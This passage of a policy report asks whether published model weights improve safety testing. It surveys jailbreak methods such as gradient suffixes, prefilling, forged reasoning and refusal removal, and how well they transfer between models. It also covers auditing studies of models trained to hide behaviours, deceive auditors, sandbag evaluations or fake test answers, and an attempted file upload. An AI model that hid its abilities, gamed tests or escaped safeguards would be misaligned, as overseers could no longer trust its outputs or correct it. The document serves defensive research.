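Cohere says that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell whether the attempt was a leftover from training or a deliberate feature. Cohere had the weights, but they did not answer the question. A record of Alibaba's training environments might have, but such a record is not part of what is published with the weights.

### The findings sorted

The table puts each finding in the group with the least access that would have been enough. Explanations have their own rows.

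| Least access | Finding | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Forged reasoning gets past refusals | The same messages worked on the closed o4-mini and GPT-5 models. |
| Ordinary queries | Long harmless reasoning gets past refusals | Researchers showed it on four closed models. |
| Ordinary queries | GLM-5.2 rarely refuses offensive cyber tasks | SaferAI found this through the developer's API. |
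| Ordinary queries | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tries to upload a file | The attempt shows up in the commands the model issues, wherever it runs. |
| Grey-box functions | Prefilling gets past refusals | Some APIs offer it, including DeepSeek's. |
| Grey-box functions | Cheap fine-tuning removes refusals | Researchers did it to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. |
| Grey-box functions | Emergent misalignment | Betley, Tan and colleagues found it in GPT-4o through the same kind of API. |
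| Weights | Refusal depends on one or a few directions | Researchers had to read and change activations. |
| Weights | Safety training mostly affects the first tokens | Researchers needed the version from before safety training, which closed developers do not offer. |
| Weights | Models mistake forged reasoning for their own | Only activations could separate this from knowing obedience. |
| Weights | Gradient-built jailbreak text | The method calculates the text from gradients. |
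| Weights | Worst-case abilities of gpt-oss | OpenAI needed full control of training, which it had before the release. |

The grouping of several findings depends on what access developers choose to offer. If every closed developer withdrew prefilling and fine-tuning, the findings in the middle group would require the weights, even though the models would be unchanged. If a developer gave outside researchers access to activations through a controlled API, the refusal direction could move into the middle group.

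### Flaw or consequence of release?

Findings that involve changing a model are open to the objection that the weakness matters only because the developer released the weights. A customer of a closed model cannot edit its refusal direction. If we counted each downloaded model stripped of its refusals as a finding, we would be crediting the release with exposing a danger it had created, and the count would rise whenever a hobbyist repeated a known edit.

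That objection holds for the repeats but not for the general result. Knowing that refusal training is a thin layer over intact abilities also helps the developers of closed models, because it implies that thieves could easily strip the refusal training from stolen weights and that a fine-tuning service needs its own safeguards. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment showed the need for those safeguards without published weights, so the explanations are the better argument for access.

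Explanations could lead to better defences. Qi, Panda and colleagues used theirs to train a model on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal, which made the model harder to break by prefilling. The finding by Zhao and colleagues suggests another defence, a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal directly and so would still work after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Anthropic already uses a probe of internal activations in Fable 5's safeguards, though it needed only its own weights to do this.

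Developers have been slow to use these results. Prefilling still worked against Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, more than two years after the explanation and suggested fix appeared. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust text that doesn't read like their own reasoning. The researchers had hoped for models that correctly recognise who is speaking, and they consider this distrust a safety problem because a model that distrusts its own reasoning may stop acting on it. Its written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what it does next.

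Their probe has also given mixed results as an attack detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted it to detect prompt injections in a Qwen and a Gemma model. It scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper treated the test as exploratory and used a somewhat different signal from the one Ye and colleagues had found most useful, so the results don't rule out a better detector.

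The models in these studies were also fairly small. Arditi and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion parameters and Ye and colleagues up to roughly 120 billion, both a small fraction of Kimi K3's size. The explanations obtained so far therefore support publishing mid-sized models much more than the most capable ones. The case for larger releases would be stronger if the biggest models turned out to work differently inside. Ye and colleagues leave that question to future work, and for closed models only the developers, or outsiders they let in, can check.

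## Do failures found on one model turn up in others?

Researchers can use an open-weight model's gradients to calculate a jailbreak, then test it on a closed product. If it works there too, the two models share a weakness, and publishing one model's weights has exposed both. A jailbreak written for a closed product can also work on an open-weight model. How often jailbreaks transfer in each direction gives a rough idea of how many findings on open-weight models are duplicates.

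### Calculated jailbreak text

The best-known attack of this kind is a suffix found by Zou and colleagues, a string that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Their program started with arbitrary text and used gradients to look for changes that would make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It tried a batch of these changes, kept the best and repeated the process for hundreds of rounds. To find a suffix that would work widely, it optimised against 25 requests and several models at once. The finished text was mostly sentence fragments that nobody would think of typing.

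The researchers built their suffixes on two open-weight model families, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on closed models with 388 requests. The figures are attack success rates.

| Closed model | Plain request | Suffix built on Vicuna | Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
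| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and another trained on its outputs. The 86.6% success rate may therefore reflect this link more than a weakness common to all language models. But the suffixes also worked on models from other companies, and Zou and colleagues thought some transfer might be normal among models trained on similar text.

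### Weaker transfer in later work

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open-weight models. They counted only the increase in harmful answers that each suffix caused. A language model graded the answers, because they considered the earlier test, which searched for set phrases, unreliable. Suffixes from the original combinations of models produced an average increase of zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. A suffix built on one size of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the other size.

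The difference came mainly from safety training. Developers had trained the resistant models on comparisons between better and worse answers, while the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate example conversations. Meade and colleagues reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI could have blocked the suffixes without telling anyone.

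Safety training also affected transfer more than openness did in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). Attacks built on the small Llama 2 worked on several GPT models but transferred least to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The paper attributes this to Meta's extensive safety training. Hermes 3, which another developer made from the same base model without that training, was much easier to attack.

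Better methods have recovered some of the lost transfer. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds a second goal to the search, suppressing the model's internal safety feature. The resulting suffixes succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 76% to GPT-4o, with few queries to either. So knowledge of one model's internals can improve an attack on another whose internals the attacker can't see. All the closed models in these tests came out before Anthropic and OpenAI added their current layers of classifiers to their products, so the results don't show that suffixes like these would get past Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

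Attacks hidden in images transferred between models much less than text attacks. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradients to alter images until an open-weight model that reads both pictures and text would answer harmful requests. They tested more than 40 such models. An image always jailbroke the model it was built on but almost never worked on another, even when the two shared the same language model or image-reading component. An image built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight and took no more steps to build than an image for a single model, but it still failed on models outside the group.

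Schaeffer and colleagues got jailbreak images to transfer only between near-copies of a model. An image built against one model raised the harmfulness score of answers from a version with some additional training data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image built against eight near-copies of a target worked almost perfectly on it, but an attacker can rarely get eight near-copies of a closed product. They did not claim that transferable images are impossible, and *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a method with significantly better transfer. It attributes the earlier failures to images fitted too closely to the model used to make them.

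*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) offers a simple explanation that fits most of these results. A jailbreak is more likely to work on a second model when it is stronger on the first and when the two models' activations on harmless text are more alike. An open-weight model is therefore a good substitute for a closed one only when the two are similar in this way.

### Closed products built on published models

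Some companies fine-tune an open-weight model on private data and sell access to the result as a closed product. Outsiders can't see the new weights, but they can study the originals. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to the original weights helps an attacker who never queries the product.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for five tasks such as coding or mathematics. They then built attacks on the original models and tested them on the fine-tuned versions, using 100 harmful requests. An attack counted as transferring only if it worked on both. Ordinary suffixes built using gradients transferred on 9% to 40% of requests, depending on the original model. Suffixes generally transferred best to models fine-tuned from the one they were built on.

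To find the reason, Tan and colleagues then trained probes on the original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would survive fine-tuning. For the smaller Llama 2, the predictions were about 75% accurate, even for a fine-tuned version not used to train the probes. Guiding the search with the probes raised the transfer rate to between 63% and 89%. For every model family, this was better than running the ordinary gradient method directly on the fine-tuned model's weights.

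Further safety training after the fine-tuning lowered the rate only to between 54% and 76%. The researchers' own defence lowered it to between 18% and 31% on the four families they tested. In this defence, the company secretly rearranges the original parameters before fine-tuning, in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged.

The targets were small models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, with no commercial filters around them. The main comparison also left out attacks that query the product and adapt to its replies, which any customer could try. Even so, unlike a customer, an attacker with the base model can run the whole search on their own computer, where nobody can detect it or ban their account. As with the OpenSSL library, a flaw in a published base model can reach many products whose owners never published anything. Those owners could benefit from the same research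 if somebody warned them, but each would have to fix its own copy.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

One jailbreak from September 2025 was first found on a closed model. A researcher at MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, had been building a tool that generated examples of AI agents misbehaving, for use in training monitors to catch them. On September 9 the researcher wondered whether the tool's instructions could be turned into a jailbreak. Getting that to work reliably on one model took two to three hours, not counting the time spent on the original tool, which already contained most of what the jailbreak needed. After about three days, the researcher had confirmed that the jailbreak worked without changes on three of the four frontier models of the time.

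The researcher later tested a refined version on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 forbidden requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, and only those with the highest score counted as successes. Each model received the requests once without reasoning and once with it, where its settings allowed both.

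| Model | Weights | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | About 96% | No improvement in resistance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber requests only | Closed | 26 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| DeepSeek models | Open | About 100% | About 100% |
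| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | About 100% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 20% | 0% |

Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when the researcher first tried, between September and November 2025. In later tests the Grok models resisted much better, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer. SpaceXAI may have acted on this specific jailbreak, but nobody has confirmed that. GLM-5.2 resisted better than the older open-weight models, although it gave at least one answer with the top score.

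Closed and open-weight models appear at both ends of the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released before Anthropic put classifiers on its products, did as badly as DeepSeek's models. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick complied almost every time, while its closed Muse Spark 1.1 returned blocked responses to all 179 jailbreak attempts with reasoning on and to 114 with it off. The two Meta models differ in more than their filters, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

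Reasoning usually helped models resist the jailbreak. In at least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning records, the model identified the request as a jailbreak attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead used its reasoning to write more detailed harmful answers. Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 15 of the requests when the researcher made them without the jailbreak, nearly always describing the information as public knowledge, and to none with it.

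### Shared weaknesses and rediscovery

The jailbreak combined several ideas, including a claim of authority, a fictional setting and an assumed persona. After finding it, the researcher searched the literature and learned that other people had already documented every component. Pliny, the jailbreaker who claimed to have broken Fable 5, independently arrived at a similar framing and used it slightly later on GPT-5.2, though both could draw on the same published ideas. Their separate discoveries show that an experienced person can find this combination without the weights, and that several people probably would.

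The researcher also removed the components one at a time. Removing one of them lowered the success rate the most on nearly every model, though the drop was 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other components varied a great deal in importance, and one made no difference on any model. The models therefore seem to share one main weakness but differ in the smaller ones.

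*Adversarial Déjà Vu* makes a similar argument about jailbreaks in general, hypothesizing that new ones mostly recombine skills from old ones. The researchers used language models to extract 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, then compressed them into about 397 basic ones. They also tested whether a dictionary built from attacks before August 15, 2024 could reproduce later ones, and report that it largely could. Broad enough categories would make almost anything look like a recombination, so the result depends on how specific the 397 skills are.

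*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers of the 2025 prompt-injection challenge took the attacks that succeeded on each model and ran them on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to fail to the same attacks. The successful attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the challenge. One template got past the closed Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios, and past the open-weight Llama 3.3 and Command-R in 33%.

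If jailbreaks behave in the same way, and closed products are usually better defended, more attacks will transfer from closed models to open-weight ones than the reverse. Many findings on open-weight models would then duplicate ones that closed-model testers already had. This also fits the old DeepSeek jailbreak that worked unchanged on V4-Pro, since successive models from one developer are closely related.

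Models don't share every weakness. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, ran seven kinds of attack on both families. DeepSeek's models partly resisted attacks produced by automated optimisation but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent across the attacks. Testing DeepSeek only with automated attacks would therefore make it look safer than it is.

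Nobody has measured how often jailbreaks are rediscovered. The rate is probably higher than for software flaws, because finders reuse a small set of published ideas and the models they attack were trained on much of the same text. Forged reasoning, which two groups found separately, is another example of rediscovery, and it worked on the closed o4-mini. But such cases are known only because somebody noticed the resemblance, and they don't include unusual jailbreaks that only one person found.

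### When a shared failure is a duplicate

If an attack works on both closed and open-weight models, both have the weakness. A finding made with access to the weights is a duplicate only if black-box search would have reached it with similar effort, and that depends on what counts as the failure.

If the failure is defined as GPT-4 answering harmful requests, the suffixes duplicated an earlier finding, because people had already been getting forbidden answers from ChatGPT with role-play for months. Trying up to four suffixes on each of the 388 requests took at most 1,552 queries, plus the computing needed to build the suffixes. According to Wu and colleagues, the black-box rewriting method PAIR finds vulnerabilities in fewer than 20 queries. At 20 queries each, the same requests would take 7,760. Published weights would therefore have saved about 6,200 queries, but needing that many more would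 not have stopped a determined tester.

Now suppose the failure is that a program can calculate nonsensical text that jailbreaks several companies' models at once. Someone typing prompts would have been very unlikely to find such text. A program can also search for it using the token probabilities that some APIs return, but in 2023 both the method and the evidence for it came from gradients. The discovery of this class of attack was a distinct finding, even though the harmful answers it produced were not distinct.

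The fine-tuned models in *One Leak Away* are harder to classify. Tan and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the base model does far better than one who must send a ready-made attack without knowing it. They did not show how many ordinary queries a customer would need to jailbreak the same models, and the number could be low for a small model without filters.

The MATS jailbreak is a much clearer case. The researcher found it in a few hours using only typed inputs, so a tester who rediscovered it using DeepSeek's weights would be repeating a result that didn't require them. FAR.AI's random combinations of mostly public techniques also broke some closed models with little effort.

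If an attack fails to transfer, that doesn't prove that finding it required the weights either. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 prompt injections that worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model and on none of the closed models in their contest. Participants found all 95 without the weights, through the same web page they used to attack the closed models, and didn't know which model they were attacking.

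## Do testers find more when they can look inside the same model?

Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of access, because models also differ in safety training, filters and the number of people attacking them. A fairer test uses one open-weight model and varies only what the testers can use. Several research groups have run such tests since 2024. Some compared ways of jailbreaking a model, and others planted a secret in a model and checked which tools exposed it.

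### Jailbreaks on a fixed model

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, tried nine kinds of attack with 60 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. On the two open-weight models, two of the attacks used more than the model's answers. These were the gradient method of Zou and colleagues and AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters a prompt and favours the versions that make a compliant answer more probable.

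The table gives the share of requests that each attack unlocked. The last two columns are worked out from the researchers' counts of prompts.

| Attack | Needs more than answers? | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Prompts per request, Llama 2 | Prompts that worked, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | Yes | 55.0% | 28.3% | 204 | 0.4% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70.0% | 13.3% | 67 | 1.4% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | No | 95.0% | 73.3% | 72 | 2.8% |
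| 78 published templates | No | 100% | 83.3% | 385 | 3.3% |
| A second set of templates and encodings | No | 100% | 100% | 150 | 10.8% |

The black-box methods in the table did better on both models. The 78 templates had more tries per request than the gradient method, but a larger share of their prompts also worked, so the extra tries do not explain the gap. As with 0DIN's catalogue, the figures leave out the time people spent writing the templates.

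The comparison was somewhat unfair to the gradient method, which got at most 75 rounds of improvement on Vicuna, compared with its usual 500 on Llama 2. AutoDAN's developers also updated their code after the test. Xu and colleagues used only small models and an automatic grader that was 92% accurate on a sample they labelled by hand. None of the nine attacks altered the weights, so the study does not cover removing refusals by editing or fine-tuning.

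One result depended on having a private copy of the model, but not on looking inside it. Chat models expect a marker at the end of the user's message, and a hosted chat service normally adds it. When Xu and colleagues left the marker out on Llama 2, the 78 templates together worked on all 60 requests instead of 50, and the share of prompts that worked rose from 3.3% to 13.9%. Under this report's definitions, this counts as grey-box access, because an API could offer the same control over formatting.

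In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used far more computing power and expertise to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

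The researchers did not run every method on every defence, and they tried a gradient attack on only one, which protects a model by adding specially chosen text to the prompt. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning, in which a second language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores, succeeded 98% of the time. This two-point gap is too small to rank the methods. The reinforcement-learning attack was not fully black-box either, because its score included the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer. An API that returned those probabilities would be enough to run it.

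Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They write that the standard gradient method evaluates 256,000 candidates (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a suffix of about 20 tokens, and that human experts routinely do better by trial and error.

They also compared people with an automated search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios, with neither side using gradients. The search broke 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries each. More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes, and together they broke all 29. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, one broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison favors the crowd, because many people attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Still, the group broke more scenarios than any of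 those three did alone, so a larger group found more failures without any access to the weights.

### Finding a planted secret

Internal evidence could matter more when testers suspect that a model has a hidden aim, because they may not know what to ask, whereas a jailbreaker knows which answer to look for. To study this, researchers train a model to keep a secret and deny having it, then see who can discover it.

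Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used the open-weight models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 to build three kinds of model that kept a secret. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed encoded instructions and would not reveal them. The third denied knowing the user's gender but tailored its advice to it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret from a conversation, with or without the output of one extra tool.

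The strongest tools worked on text. One was prefilling. A similar one had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that training had taught the model to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. When the auditor asked directly, these tools exposed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues class both tools as black-box, but they count as grey-box here because they let the tester write part of the conversation that an ordinary customer may not control.

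The white-box tools did worse on direct questions, though they still beat reading the conversation alone on two of the three secrets. One of them, the logit lens, shows which words are most probable at the model's middle layers, before the final output. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can label. An earlier study of the word game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that the secret word "smile" reached a high probability in those middle layers while the model gave hints, although the model never said it. But a model can simply refuse a question with little processing of its secret, so the tools may have nothing to detect.

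Nearly every tool failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Success improved notably when Cywiński and colleagues combined prefilling with either a request for the word in another language or random noise added to the activations. Adding noise requires white-box access, so here internal access improved a text-based method. Asking in another language also worked and needed no such access.

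The first draft of their paper reported a larger advantage for the white-box tools. The training data for two of the secrets had contained little besides the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank. This matters for every study of planted secrets, because recent, narrow training may leave traces that a secret acquired in ordinary training would not.

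### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, people who don't know what has been planted in a model try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered a hidden objective in a game run by Marks and colleagues (2025). Games with people are hard to repeat because people can't search again for a secret they have learned. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, which let them run each comparison hundreds of times.

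Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through example conversations, and used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to admit to it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). The auditor could always chat with the model and had at most one additional tool in each test. It made ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in total.

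The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using plain chat. Prefilling, writing the user's turn and continuing raw text each gave a success rate of about 35% when the auditor used them unaided. When a helper model wrote many varied inputs for these tools, the success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, the highest in the study. How well the white-box tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

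| Behaviour taught through | Training against confession | White-box tools on average, against plain chat | Best result with raw-text continuation and a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9%, against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About the same, near 34% | A modest gain |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | Almost no gain |

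On the hardest models (last row), no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The white-box tools helped only with the easiest group, and the researchers had tuned their tools on six of the 14 models in that group. Some tools made the results worse. One nudged the models' activations towards honesty, which made the models admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. The auditor then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

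Internal evidence helped with some behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with another white-box tool that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two text-based tools that used a helper. On the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while having the model write the user's messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the auditor where to look.

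These results do not settle whether white-box tools add anything to strong text-based tools, because Sheshadri and colleagues never gave the auditor both at once. A tool with a lower overall score can still find things the others miss. Petri, a program that puts models through many scripted situations, scored 30.9% overall, below plain chat, but it exposed models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. A white-box tool could complement the best text-based tools in the same way, but a fair test would need to combine them.

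The auditor's ability may also have limited the results. One model secretly faked solutions by writing in the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders gave a close clue by pointing to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor still asked generic coding questions and missed the secret. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the design of the tools to matter less as auditors improve.

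### Models that pretend to be weaker

Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is, for example by failing a test of dangerous skills on purpose. It is harder to catch than a hidden opinion, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, set two small teams against each other. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them, Baobab and Maple, odd habits to mislead the investigators.

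The blue team did not know which models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct worked examples. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
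|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that it was confident only Cedar was fit for release, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural and prompting did not bring out its real ability.

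The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, and the blue team would have done somewhat better by relying on them. But the probes also flagged harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them. Training worked better. Cedar's scores jumped after it was trained on a single correct example, and in later analysis one example from the right test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. The blue team ran out of time to try training on the hacking exercises, where it would probably have caught Oak.

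The successful method required training the model, which a fine-tuning API could allow without releasing the weights. The probes, however, needed access to activations. The rules also favoured the probes, since the red team could train its models to fool black-box detectors but not white-box ones. There was only one blue team and ten models, counting a practice game, so Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often each method would work. They also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

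### Why the kind of failure matters

These studies reach different conclusions partly because the failures they examine leave different evidence. A successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer that the tester can judge at once, and the tester can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Knowing what happened inside the model can therefore at most speed up the search.

A hidden behaviour appears only when somebody raises the right subject. Suppose a model favours one country only when users ask about a particular kind of treaty, and one conversation in 2,000 touches on it. A tester who reads 500 varied conversations has about a 22% chance of seeing an example, and might not find it suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check a guess about the behaviour but hard to come up with the right one. Internal tools could help by suggesting guesses, but in their study a helper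 model that generated many varied inputs usually did this better.

Sandbagging can defeat even a tester who asks exactly the right question, because the model answers wrongly and the output alone does not show whether it could have done better. The case for access beyond typed inputs is strongest here, though the evidence comes from one game, and training the model helped the testers more than reading its activations did.

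All three studies of concealment are also limited because the researchers planted the secrets and relied at least partly on Llama 3.3. None tested whether access to the weights would expose a harmful aim that a model had picked up by accident, which is the failure that worries auditors most.

### Deeper access without publication

The best-known argument for giving auditors more than black-box access came before most of these experiments. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare testing an AI system by its outputs to judging a program without reading or changing its code. Like Charnock and colleagues, they argue that auditors cannot try every possible input. Auditors therefore test what they already think of and miss rare failures. With only black-box access, they also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind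 it. A developer who knows the tests could train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues expected white-box methods to find problems more reliably, through gradient attacks, study of the model's internals and fine-tuning that brings out dormant abilities. The later comparisons best support the case for fine-tuning. They give mixed support for studying internals and little support for the claim that white-box attacks are more efficient, at least for writing jailbreak prompts. The general point about coverage still holds, since plain chat missed the hidden behaviour in nearly two-thirds of AuditBench runs.

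Google has argued the opposite. According to Casper and colleagues, it said while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries less risk than deeper access, and leaves open when auditors need more.

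Auditors can look inside a model without its weights being published, so none of this is an argument for publishing them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on a model, including gradient attacks and fine-tuning, but cannot copy its parameters. To prevent leaks, they suggest purpose-built APIs, secure sites where auditors work on the developer's machines, and legal duties like those that bind auditors in other industries. They also want auditors to see training data, methods and the results of internal tests. These don't come with a downloaded model, so a vetted auditor could learn things that the public could not. One example is Cohere's unanswered question about where the Qwen upload attempt came from.

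Each arrangement trades the number of testers against the depth of their access and their freedom from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who can test | What they can use | Who controls the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Anyone with an account | Inputs and outputs | The developer, which can ban accounts |
| API with extra functions | Customers, or researchers the developer approves | Prefilling, token probabilities or fine-tuning | The developer, which can withdraw a function |
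| Vetted deep access | A small number of approved auditors | Gradients, activations and perhaps training records | The developer, or a regulator if the law requires access |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Everything in the model, but not its training records or the developer's filters | Nobody, after the download |

Most outside auditors do not have the access described in the third row. Cywiński and colleagues wrote in 2025 that external auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, and this was still the norm in 2026. Even the government testers' privileged access was mainly to OpenAI's safeguards, not the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues describe APIs that would go further, but these are a workable design rather than a service that auditors can use.

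Vetted access also lets developers influence who examines a model and what they may say about it. A developer could turn away a critic or insist on approving a report before publication. A regulator could choose the auditors instead, which would make them more independent but would not increase their number. People who download a model need nobody's permission to test it, and others can repeat their work on the same file. The three studies of planted secrets depended on this. Researchers from Anthropic, which sells closed models, took part in all of them, but each team released its altered models, so outsiders can check the results.

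No experiment has compared one white-box team with twenty, so we don't know whether adding testers helps white-box work. The crowd in Nasr and colleagues' contest outdid its best member, but its members only typed text. If each team had an independent 40% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, at least one of five teams would find it 92% of the time. But teams that use the same tools would probably fail on the same models, so the extra teams would add much less. Petri's results suggest that a new method can expose behaviours that repeated attempts with the old one miss. Twenty vetted teams with different methods might therefore find more than a thousand downloaders running the same program.
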